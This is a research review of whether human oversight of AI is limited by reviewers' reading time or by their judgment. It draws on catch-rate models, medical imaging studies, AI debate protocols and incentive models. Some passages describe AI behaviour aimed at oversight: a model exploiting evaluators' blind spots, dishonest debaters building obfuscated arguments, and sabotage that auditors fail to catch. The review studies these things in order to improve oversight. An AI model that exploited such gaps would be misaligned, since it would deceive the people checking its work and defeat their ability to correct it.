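# Is human oversight of AI limited by how much people can read or by how well they can judge?

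## What the two limits are and how to tell them apart

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what AI systems do, check what they produce and step in when something is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Much of the AI now in use depends on it. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems, which are AI programs that plan and carry out tasks over several steps, and found that 74% relied primarily on human evaluation (cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

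A reviewer, meaning anyone who checks AI output, can let an error through in two ways. They may never properly examine the flawed item, usually because there is too much to read, or they may examine it carefully and wrongly conclude that it is fine. More staff or shorter documents should help with the first problem, and better-qualified reviewers should help with the second. An organisation that misidentifies its problem can spend a lot on the wrong solution.

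### Who reviews, and for what

While a company trains a model, paid annotators rate or compare its answers, and training then pushes the model towards the answers they preferred. The model can therefore learn mistakes that the annotators overlook. Before an output takes effect, someone with the authority to reject it may have to approve it. For example, a physician signs an AI-drafted report, or a programmer reads a pull request (a proposed code change) before it enters the product. Afterwards, auditors may review a sample of outputs to estimate the quality of the whole. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in head scans and is overseen by several of these people. The radiologist on duty reviews the tool's flags, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for drift in the tool's performance.

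Programmers who use coding agents spread oversight out further. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the authors' company. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for instance by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

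Oversight of this sort will be a legal duty in the European Union. The current text of the AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Governments gave final approval to an amendment in June 2026, and the duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

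### Throughput, judgment and effort

Reading throughput is how much material a reviewer can properly examine in a given time. Naito (2026) expects AI-assisted submissions to outgrow review capacity in fields such as patent examination. *Flow-by-Flow*, the paper that makes this prediction, writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the minutes one proper review takes, and C is the minutes reviewers have. When V × L exceeds C, either coverage (the share of outputs that a reviewer examines at all) falls or reviewers read each output less thoroughly.

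Judgment is the ability to reach the right verdict on an item, given enough time to examine it. For example, a physician who does not know that two drugs interact will not learn it by rereading the prescription.

Effort is how much of the available time and skill a reviewer uses. It matters in addition to the two limits because a well-trained reviewer with an hour to spare can still approve a bad answer without checking it properly. One of the 12 AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) admitted to knowingly skipping checks: "It is more of a discipline problem." Low effort isn't always a fault, though. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out when checking takes more time than it saves. If a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error that is there and ten to repair it, and a missed error wastes ten hours, checking saves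 time overall only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

Two rates describe the results of review. The catch rate is the share of flawed items that reviewers mark as flawed, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items they mark as flawed. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who marks everything as flawed has a perfect catch rate. The ceiling is the catch rate a given reviewer would reach with unlimited time, so it measures judgment.

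Over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer or advice when it is wrong, is better treated as an outcome with more than one possible cause than as a separate cause of error. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, an Anthropic model that checked financial briefs by looking up figures in company filings. When Lijo told it that 3% of the drafts were wrong, although the true rate was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When its instructions gave the true rate, it let none through. Every review that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it, so in this test over-reliance came entirely from reduced effort. People may differ, because when Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 participants supervise a coding agent, some misread evidence of a defect that was already in front of them, which is a failure of judgment.

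### Why a missed error looks the same from outside

When a reviewer misses a flaw and approves the output, the file records only the approval. It looks the same whether the reviewer ran out of time, misunderstood the item or barely glanced at it. In most cases nobody learns of the miss, and as Naito points out, an institution can respond only to the errors it detects.

Radiology has gone furthest in finding out why a reviewer passed something they should have caught. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe a study in which Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest x-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the misses, the clinician never looked at the nodule. In another 25% the clinician looked at it only briefly, and in 45% the clinician looked at it long or repeatedly and still did not report it. Without eye tracking,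 these three kinds of miss would look the same. The 30% figure is the most reliable, because the split between the other two depends on a single cut-off in viewing time. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* warns that this cut-off may misclassify errors, since some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others.

Asking reviewers which limit caused a miss does not settle the question. Wu and Wolfe report that people who had just searched a scene remembered where they had looked no better than they could guess where someone else would have looked. Programmers can be similarly unaware of how they review code. In *First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment on human code review, participants were less likely to find one of two planted defects when its file came last, though the effect was not significant for the other defect. Nearly three quarters of participants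 said that position had made no difference to finding the affected defect. That defect was no harder to understand at the end of the list than at the start, so at least some of the additional misses were not failures of judgment.

Records of reading time are of limited help in telling the two limits apart. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code, some of it falsely labelled as written by an AI. Reviewers looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% where it was more complex, but the length of their eye movements, a proxy for thoroughness, stayed about the same. The study did not score whether anyone found the planted faults, so the extra time shows attention but not whether that attention caught anything.

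Some cases remain ambiguous whichever instrument is used. Many participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study ran generic checks on the agent's code when only a specific check would have exposed the defect, and they were often confident afterwards. They may not have made the effort to think of a better check, or they may have lacked the judgment to know one. These explanations are hard to tell apart from the outcome alone.

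### A simple model of the catch rate

A short formula shows how the limits combine:

catch rate after t minutes = D × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

D is the ceiling where the curve flattens out, t is the time a reviewer spends on an item, and τ (tau) sets how quickly reading brings the reviewer close to that ceiling. After τ minutes, a reviewer has found about 63% of what they would ever find, and after 2τ minutes, about 86%.

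The curve's shape comes from industrial inspection. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Two-component model of security inspection*, treat inspection as a search for something suspicious followed by a decision about it. The curve rises because more time improves the search, and it levels off at a height that reflects the decisions, which more time does not improve. The researchers fitted such curves to data from 416 airport screeners who judged 40 x-ray images of bags, half of them containing a bomb, with a good fit (average r² above 0.8). Lijo uses the same exponential for checking AI drafts but without a ceiling, so a reviewer who spends enough time finds everything. Much of the dispute is about whether that is realistic for AI output.

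The formula is a simplification, and the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day, of which 50 are flawed, and five reviewers have 2,400 minutes between them. Let the ceiling D be 0.6 and τ be 4 minutes. If the reviewers read everything, they have 2.4 minutes for each output and catch about 13.5 of the 50 flaws. With twice the staff, they would have 4.8 minutes for each output and catch about 21. With unlimited time, they would catch at most 30. If training instead raised D to 0.9, the original five would catch about 20 with no extra time, nearly the same gain as from doubling the staff.

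At the start, the reviewers miss 36.5 flaws. Lack of time accounts for 16.5 of these, the gap between 13.5 and 30, and errors of judgment account for the other 20. But the two causes overlap. Perfect judgment at the present pace would catch only about 9 of those 20, because the reviewers would not reach the other 11 in 2.4 minutes, so catching those would take both more time and better judgment.

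Which limit is larger also depends on the workload. If the system starts producing 2,000 outputs a day with 100 flaws, and nobody hires more reviewers, the reviewers have 1.2 minutes for each output and catch about 15.6 of the flaws. Lack of time now accounts for some 44 misses and judgment for 40, so time has become the larger limit even though the reviewers are as skilled as before.

The formula also shows that different causes can produce the same catch rate. Reviewers with a ceiling of 27% and unlimited time would catch the same 13.5 flaws out of 50. So would reviewers with a ceiling of 90% who have 2.4 minutes for each output but stop after 1.4.

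### Tests that separate the limits

To find out which kind of team it has, an organisation has to change something and see whether the catch rate moves. It also needs to know the right answers, which usually means planting flaws among the real outputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes separate indicators, measuring competence by the catch rate on planted flaws, vigilance by the trend in that rate, and review time against the time allowed. Planted flaws can be easier to find than natural ones, as Lijo cautions, so the absolute rates may overstate how well reviewers catch real flaws.

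The table gives the expected result in pure cases, where reviewers fall short in one respect only.

| Change | Reviewers lack time | Reviewers lack judgment | Reviewers hold back effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| More minutes per item | Catch rate rises, then levels off | No change | Little change, as the minutes go unused |
| More colleagues, who divide the items | Same as more minutes | No change | Little change |
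| More colleagues, who all read every item | Catch rate rises | Catch rate rises only if they misjudge different items | Some rise, unless each leaves the work to the others |
| More expertise | Catch rate rises only if experts also read faster | Catch rate rises | Little change |
| Higher pay for accuracy | Little change | Little change | Catch rate rises |

The most direct test is to give reviewers more time. Of the three imaginary teams, the original one goes from 13.5 catches to 21 when its minutes double, while the team with the 27% ceiling does not improve. The team that stops early does not improve either unless its habits change, so the experimenter has to record how many minutes reviewers use as well as how many they get. Patent offices have in effect run the test in reverse. Naito cites research on promotions that cut the hours an examiner gets for each application. After promotion,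 examiners searched less, granted more patents and granted weaker ones. Promotion presumably did not make them worse judges, so the lost time is the more likely cause.

Adding reviewers can increase reading time or improve judgment. Dividing the items among them only adds reading time. If two people read the same item separately, each may also catch flaws the other misses, depending on how much their blind spots overlap. With unlimited time, two reviewers who could each catch at most 60% of the flaws would together catch 42 of the 50 if their errors were independent, but only 30 if they missed the same ones. The AI Act relies on this kind of second review in one area. The European Commission's text requires two competent people to verify a biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

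A gain from expertise is hard to interpret because experts can catch more than novices even when time is short. In the formula, a higher ceiling raises the catch rate proportionally at any reading speed. Experts may also be faster. In Ghylin and colleagues' study, trained screeners were much better than untrained ones at telling bombs from harmless bags (0.87 against 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing), and they also correctly identified bombs faster (5.7 seconds against 9.1). Training was thus associated with improvement in both search and decision. Isolating judgment requires comparing experts and novices when neither group is short of time.

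Paying reviewers more for accuracy mainly tests effort, and the result can mislead if the bonus rewards only catches. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance*, ten people doing an inspection task shifted their decision criteria depending on how likely faults were and the consequences of errors. A reviewer who earns more for each catch may reject more outputs. In the example, a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher would mean 95 more sound outputs sent back every day, and the catch rate would rise without anyone reading more carefully. The bonus therefore has to reward correct approvals too.

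A more laborious method avoids some of these problems by measuring search and decision separately. In *Inspection of Sheet Materials*, Drury (1975) had glass inspectors look for known defects in whole sheets. In a separate experiment, he showed them a single small dot and asked only whether it was above or below the required standard. He then combined the two results to predict performance in the factory. With AI output, the equivalent would be to show a reviewer one paragraph or one function and ask for a verdict on that alone. Some of the passages would have to be sound, since otherwise the reviewer could guess that every selected passage was flawed. A reviewer who still approves the flawed ones, with plenty of time and a reason to care, has reached the limit of their judgment.

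## Theoretical arguments about review time and human error

The formula for the catch rate does not determine the ceiling for the AI outputs that matter most. Researchers disagree about how high that ceiling is, and they have argued mostly from thought experiments and mathematics.

### The case that time is the main limit

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI whose work they could not reliably check unaided. Its advocates often justify it with the example of an extremely capable AI whose actions have subtle properties that people cannot understand. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that this example leaves out the more central case, in which AI systems take too many actions for people to investigate each one fully, even though people could eventually understand any one of them. In his view, scalable oversight is then mostly a way to get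 better checking from the same amount of human labour.

Shlegeris argues that a company with many actions to check will spend a tiny amount of labour on each compared with the budget of the whole AI project. He also thinks that much of the risk comes from early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would get past reviewers who spent the entire project budget on it, but very plausible that it would get past reviewers with an ordinary budget.

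In the formula, he expects a high ceiling and a large τ. Suppose, for illustration, that the ceiling is 95% and τ is ten hours. Reviewers who get 30 minutes per action would catch fewer than 5% of the dangerous ones, and reviewers who get 30 hours would catch about 90%. A company that only tried giving reviewers 30 minutes could easily conclude that they were incompetent.

Shlegeris makes an exception for arbitrarily subtle actions. Checking some of them would exceed the project's entire budget, so it makes no practical difference whether people could understand those actions with infinite time.

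He also separates throughput from latency, which is how long a verdict takes to arrive. An agent sits idle while it waits for approval of a risky action, and training that updates a model as it goes works less well when the labels come late. Hiring more reviewers raises throughput but does little to reduce latency if a single review takes a day and reviewers can't split it up.

In the comments, one reader asked what it could mean to understand a single action, since a maze-solving AI's left turn makes sense only as part of its route. The reply gave the example of a pull request. Its reviewer has to understand parts of the code base, the AI's tests and the purpose of the change, but only needs to know how good the solution is, not what the best possible one would be. For the maze, it would probably be enough to look at where the AI ends up and the resources it used to get there. This answers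 the objection for self-contained pieces of work. It is less convincing when harm builds up over many actions that each look fine, because the reviewer has to understand the whole sequence, and a budget per action is the wrong measure.

If larger models learn more from each label, developers could also buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each one, which would give reviewers more time per item during training. This would not help with approving actions in deployment, where the workload depends on the number of actions.

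### The case that some outputs defeat reviewers however long they look

Jan Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a 2023 talk from his time leading alignment research at OpenAI, that AI can do harder tasks as it progresses, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. He expects training on human feedback to start failing around the point where AI can do tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

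His main example is a code base written by a model and full of subtle bugs, which a reviewer could miss for lack of time or skill. He sorts tasks into levels, which make the difference clearer. On level one, people can evaluate the work alone. On level two, they need an AI assistant trained only on level-one tasks. The assistant might point to a line of code and give an input that makes it fail, and the person then confirms the bug. Here people can recognise the flaw but have trouble finding it, so more time would also help. On level three, the assistant's evidence needs checking too. For instance, the bug may show up only in a complicated test case, which may have bugs of its own.

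Leike thinks people evaluate less well at higher levels, and he doubts that anyone has a good way to tell which economic policies are good. He also sees no clear way to know when to trust the assistant. A model might be better than its trainers at recognising when they can't check a task, and exploit that. Still, he argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, including in alignment research, and that much useful research may be at level two.

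In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith is more worried about the part he calls conceptual research. He distinguishes fields by how people evaluate work in them. In some, people try to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In ordinary science the questions are fuzzier, but people keep correcting their answers with experiments and formal methods, and he thinks they have a strong record of evaluating such work. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some of the theory of AI alignment, there is no experiment to run before someone has to decide whether to rely on the work, so people judge it by thinking and arguing about it.

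Experts in these fields continue to disagree, which is evidence that this method is weak. This bears directly on the dispute with Shlegeris, because if two philosophers have studied the same argument for twenty years and still disagree about whether it is sound, at least one of them is wrong despite having had plenty of time.

Carlsmith also gives an example in which extra labour does not help. A giant team of average crowd workers probably could not evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if the job were split into many small tasks and they could listen to AIs debate the relevant points. Human string theorists might likewise be unable to evaluate superhuman string theory. Carlsmith calls it an open question how far such methods go, and expects them to do better on work at the level of the best human experts, which is his main concern. Where they fail, he would put more weight on evidence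 about how the AI produced the work, such as its behaviour on tasks that people can check.

Shlegeris and Carlsmith could both be right, because they are considering different kinds of AI output. A routine code change has tests, documentation and a specification, so a patient reviewer can usually work out whether it is sound, but a strategy for controlling future AI systems has none of these. Neither estimates how much of the dangerous output resembles such a strategy.

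### How debate cuts the reading

Debate is a proposal for saving the reviewer's time, and its theory specifies exactly how much a judge has to read. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a game in which two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

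In their first illustration, two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this line of argument, which the debaters chose because they think the answer depends on it, rather than a full list of beaches, prices and temperatures. If both AIs debate well, the way that line ends is evidence about all the other lines they could have pursued.

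The saving is easier to measure in a calculation. Suppose one AI, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below roughly a million. Checking her total directly means testing every number. Instead, Alice splits the total into a count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of those counts is also false, and the other AI, Bob, names a half with a false count. They repeat this within the half Bob names, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition in each round and whether that one number is prime.

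*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar saving with less back-and-forth. Alice writes out every step of the calculation, and Bob gives the address of one step that does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the address, the two inputs and the result of that step. For a calculation with a million steps, the address takes about 20 bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads about 23 bits. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one bit.

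Both papers assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is a procedure that never makes a mistake on the final question it receives. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be this reliable. They think that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do, but they do not know whether people are above that threshold. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. A judge may also have to rule on an inference full of unfamiliar technical terms, or follow a debate of 100 statements while keeping only three in mind.

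*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a version of debate that does not assume unlimited computing power. Its example is a long contract drafted by a model, in which a single misplaced comma could cost millions. One AI writes out the full argument that the contract is correct, the other disputes a step, and people judge only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the contract is. This works only if there is a complete argument that people could check by reading all of it, and if the AI can write it out. This is close to the situation Shlegeris describes, and a co-author of the paper, commenting on his post, called it the purest quantitative case for debate.

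The 2023 paper also allows for judges who disagree with each other. Suppose an AI is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and it excludes one study for a methodological flaw. It must state the probability that a person would agree about the flaw, say three quarters. If the other AI objects, the question goes to a group of raters, and the first AI wins if roughly three quarters of them agree. The number of judgments still does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can be large. The published protocol requires measuring the raters' rate of agreement to within a fraction of a percentage point, which by its formula takes about 20 million judgments even when the conclusion is not very sensitive to any single probability. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

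Under this approach, the right answer to a question of judgment is whatever raters would say on average. Random errors average out, but a mistake most raters share is treated as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their 2023 results can extend to a judge who is consistently wrong on some questions.

An average error rate understates this problem, because the debaters influence which step the judge sees. A judge who is right about 95% of all possible steps could still decide many debates wrongly if a debater steers towards the other 5%. Irving and colleagues saw something similar in a small test that used an image classifier as the judge. Successful lies about handwritten digits clustered on 8 and 9, although the researchers suspected that a rule of the game caused the clustering.

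### Flaws that nobody can locate

All of these savings depend on Bob being able to find the false step. In tests with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano found that he often cannot (*Debate update*, 2020). A dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear example in which Alice falsely claims that a number is prime, when it is the product of two very large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. Alice and Bob both know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which. Whichever interval Bob picks,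 Alice divides it again, and he will almost certainly end up at a number that is not a factor.

The same thing can happen in an ordinary argument. Suppose it has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and exactly one is wrong. If nobody has any idea where the flaw is, checking ten random steps finds it 1% of the time, and an even chance of finding it takes 500 checks. The judge in this example would always recognise the bad step on reading it, so the problem is how much there is to read. A determined organisation could read all 1,000 steps. It could not check all the intervals of a number hundreds of digits long, so that case belongs with the arbitrarily subtle actions that Shlegeris excepts.

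The 2025 paper changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob gives the probability that each part is true. Alice must then pick a part where Bob's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part and ends with a human judgment. If one of 1,000 parts is false and nobody knows which, Bob can give each part a one-in-1,000 chance of being false. Alice cannot show that any estimate is far off, so she gains almost nothing from the obfuscation.

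This protection also lets Bob defeat a correct argument if small doubts about its parts add up to a large doubt about the whole. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only with what the paper calls a stable argument, in which slightly changing the probability of each part changes the probability of the conclusion by no more than a limited multiple of that change. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold is not stable, so Alice would need another way to argue for the same conclusion. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the paper's original definition of stability that had affected its main theorem.

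Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, show how much easier stable arguments are to check. Suppose Alice lists two thirds of the papers in a field as supporting some claim, which counts as true if a majority do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she listed don't support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. Ten such checks would expose her about 94% of the time, compared with 1% for the single flaw in 1,000 steps. But if she lists 50 out of 99 papers, one false entry changes the result, and Bob may have to check all 50. Their protocol lets Bob win by showing that an argument is this fragile.

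When an argument has several layers, the chances multiply. With a one-in-four chance at each of three layers, Bob has at least a 1-in-64 chance of exposing a lie in each run, so the debate has to be repeated a few hundred times to be fairly sure of catching it. Checking every branch would be far more work, since 99 papers at each of three layers makes 970,299 items. Li and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can do substantially better as long as it treats human judgment as a black box that it can only query. They say all earlier theory of debate has treated it this way. The theory therefore covers in detail how much people have to read, but it assumes that they judge what they read correctly.

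### When more reviewers buy more accuracy

Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of randomly chosen judges as one way to address human bias. This helps only if the judges are more likely to be right than wrong. The table assumes that judges decide independently and that each item is either right or wrong.

| Number of reviewers | Majority correct if each is right 60% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 40% of the time |
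|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The middle column shows the result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. Individual mistakes go in different directions and cancel out, so adding reviewers improves accuracy even though nobody becomes a better judge. The right-hand column applies to items on which a shared bias misleads most people, such as a fluent answer that repeats a common misconception. For these items, a larger panel makes the wrong verdict more likely, and the panel's agreement makes that verdict look more trustworthy.

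Real work contains both kinds of item. Suppose reviewers are right 60% of the time on four fifths of the items and 40% of the time on the rest. One reviewer gets 56% of the items right, and a panel of 25 gets about 71%. No panel, however large, can get more than 80%. This is the ceiling from the first section, but it now applies to the whole group of reviewers, and raising it requires different reviewers or better evidence.

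The voting rule matters too, especially when people miss flaws because they are in a hurry. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a flaw, independently of the others. A panel of 25 that decides by majority vote will usually pass the flawed item. If one objection is enough to stop it, the panel will almost certainly catch the flaw. But if each reviewer also has an independent 10% chance of objecting to a sound item, the same rule stops about 93% of sound items. A second look at each objection could separate the real flaws from the false alarms, provided the reviewers can recognise a real flaw once someone has pointed to it. In that case, their difficulty was finding the flaw, and the extra labour was worthwhile.

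### Models in which the two limits interact

The arguments so far treat time and judgment as separate. Two recent lines of work model cases where the volume or quality of AI output changes how well people review. Both rely on assumptions about reviewers rather than studies of people.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) considers a coding agent with an automatic guard that gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person for approval. The simulated reviewer's accuracy is 100% until the number of cases exceeds a set capacity, then falls by two percentage points with each further case, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 cases, for example, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25, half of those around the 50th case, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

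Turan ran this on 125 actions with different thresholds. A guard that escalates too few actions lets dangerous ones through itself, but escalating too many uses up the reviewer's attention on routine cases before some of the dangerous ones arrive. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best setting escalated 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while escalating everything let through 57%. With a capacity of 50, the best setting escalated 72% and let through 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% when everything was escalated.

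In the simple formula, spreading the same minutes over more outputs lowers the share of flaws that reviewers catch but never the total number. In Turan's model the total can also fall, so an organisation could make itself safer by asking its reviewers to look at less. As Turan says, this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue, and experiments would be needed to show how people actually tire. The mix of actions is also unusual, because Turan labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking, whereas most of what a working agent does is presumably routine. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to any real deployment, though escalating too much would still be possible wherever reviewers tire in roughly this way.

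The other model concerns effort. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, published by Wharton, summarises work by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI makes fewer errors, its reviewers spend more of their time confirming correct work, and the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply. Even if a person and an AI together would give the best results, a rational manager may rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, delay adopting it, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

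If a reviewer's pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the cost of getting any effort from them grows without limit as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) credits this idea to a 2025 paper by Bastani and Cachon and proves a more general version. Suppose the AI makes an error with probability p, and a reviewer who makes an effort catches it with probability q. The final output is wrong with probability p if the reviewer does nothing, and p × (1 − q) if they make an effort. Effort therefore raises the chance of a correct output by only p × q, which shrinks towards zero as the AI improves.

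The bonus needed to make checking worthwhile rises as the AI makes fewer errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a proper check takes effort the reviewer values at $1 and catches 80% of errors, and that the employer pays a bonus whenever the final output is correct. The bonus must be at least $1 divided by the product of the AI's error rate and the share of errors the check catches. That is $12.50 per item when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $125 at 1%, and $1,250 at 0.1%. The employer pays it on nearly every item, since nearly every item is correct whether or not anyone checked.

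Planting errors would change this calculation. If one item in 20 contains a planted error, a $25 bonus for each one caught gives the reviewer the same reason to check, and costs the employer about $1 per item, however good the AI becomes. This works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real ones and, as with any bonus for catches, also have a reason to approve sound work. Another remedy, suggested in Wharton's article, is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. That helps only if they have an accurate idea of what the AI can do. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge the AI's abilities, which affects where they put their effort and whether a more capable AI improves joint results at all.

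## Experiments on time pressure, fatigue and rare errors

The models above rely on assumptions about how reviewers respond to a heavier workload, and medical researchers have measured that response. A biopsy, a chemical stain or a later diagnosis usually shows whether a patient had cancer, so researchers can score each physician's verdict. Physicians also work through long queues of similar images, which lets researchers vary the time or the number of cases while keeping the material comparable.

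Checking scans and checking AI-written text or code both involve looking for a few flaws among many sound items, usually at the reviewer's own pace and with more work waiting. But a tumour sits in one place in an image, and a specialist may need only seconds to judge it. A flaw in a program may come from how two distant files interact or from a missing safety check, and the reviewer can run the code as well as read it. An effect found in medicine is therefore more likely to have the same direction in AI review than the same size.

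### Reading the same material with more or less time

The CAMELYON16 competition, held in 2015 and 2016, tested programs that look for breast cancer spread to the lymph nodes. To compare the programs with people, Ehteshami Bejnordi, Veta and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic assessment of deep learning algorithms for detection of lymph node metastases*, asked 11 pathologists to examine 129 slides of lymph-node tissue, 49 of which contained cancer. The pathologists had a target of two hours, which four others had shown to be realistic, but could take longer if needed. They took between 72 and 180 minutes. A twelfth pathologist examined the same slides with no time limit.

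| | 11 pathologists with a two-hour target | One pathologist without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 2 hours (median) | About 30 hours |
| Average time per slide | 56 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Catch rate | 62.8% | 93.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.3% |

The twelfth pathologist caught 46 of the 49 cancers, while the panel members averaged about 31. Her false alarm rate was almost the same as theirs, so she did not catch more simply by flagging more slides. The panel mostly missed small deposits. It caught 92.9% of the slides with a deposit more than 2 mm across, but only 38.3% of the slides with only smaller deposits. Even its best member missed more than a third of the slides with only small deposits.

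If the whole difference came from time, lack of time would explain 31 of the 37 percentage points that the panel missed, making reading throughput by far the larger limit. In the formula from the first section, τ would be about 50 seconds, and doubling the panel's time to four hours would raise its catch rate to about 84%.

The study can't establish this, because only one person worked without a time limit. She had more than ten years' experience, while the panel included a trainee and only three pathologists with a special interest in breast disease. She also worked on a screen at high magnification and marked every deposit, whereas the panel looked through microscopes and gave each slide a single rating. Marking every deposit may have made her more thorough, even without the extra time. The panel may also have made less effort because Dutch hospitals must apply a chemical stain to any slide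 that looks free of cancer, so pathologists there are used to a second check that will catch much of what they miss.

The twelfth pathologist's results also suggest that a ceiling exists. After 30 hours she had still missed 27.6% of the individual deposits that the stain revealed. She classified most slides correctly anyway, because one deposit is enough to show that a slide contains cancer. Similarly, a reviewer of AI output needs to find only one serious error to reject a report but all of them to correct it, and the ceiling may be much lower for correction.

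In a 2015 pilot experiment, five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal pace and 12 others of similar difficulty twice as fast. They made major misses in 6 of 60 scans at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at double speed, a rise from 10% to about 27%. Four of the five did worse when they hurried. Because the same people read at both speeds, their knowledge was the same, so lost time is the likely cause. With so few scans, though, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points. The experiment also doesn't show how many of the six misses at normal speed more time would have prevented, because nobody read more slowly than usual.

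Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports Muroff and Berlin's objection that many papers on reading speed rest on small numbers of radiologists and scans. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) reports that in a two-year study of ordinary practice at a London teaching hospital, speed seemed to contribute less to errors than other human and technical factors did. This is compatible with the pilot's result, because the pilot made the same people hurry, whereas radiologists who are fast by habit may be more skilled or may get simpler scans.

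When work is longer and more complicated, even a generous time limit may be too short to show the best that reviewers can do. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave AI-assisted auditors of research projects 90 minutes each. The auditors' ability to tell flawed from sound work, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.59 at the end, but this change was within the margin of error.

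### Fatigue in the laboratory

Reviewers with enough time for each item could still do worse as the hours pass. Psychologists call a fall in detection during a monitoring task a vigilance decrement. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, trace the idea to radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist N. H. Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and he recommended shifts of no more than 30 minutes.

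Later experiments found similar declines in simulated baggage screening, factory inspection and driving. Some regulators responded, for instance by requiring airport baggage screeners to take breaks every 20 to 30 minutes. But almost all of this research took place in laboratories. Of 608 studies that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found in a medical database, only four looked for this decline in people doing their real jobs. Detection declined in a wartime study of radar operators and a Norwegian study of breast screening, but not in a later study of radar operators or a study of baggage screeners.

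### Fatigue in breast screening

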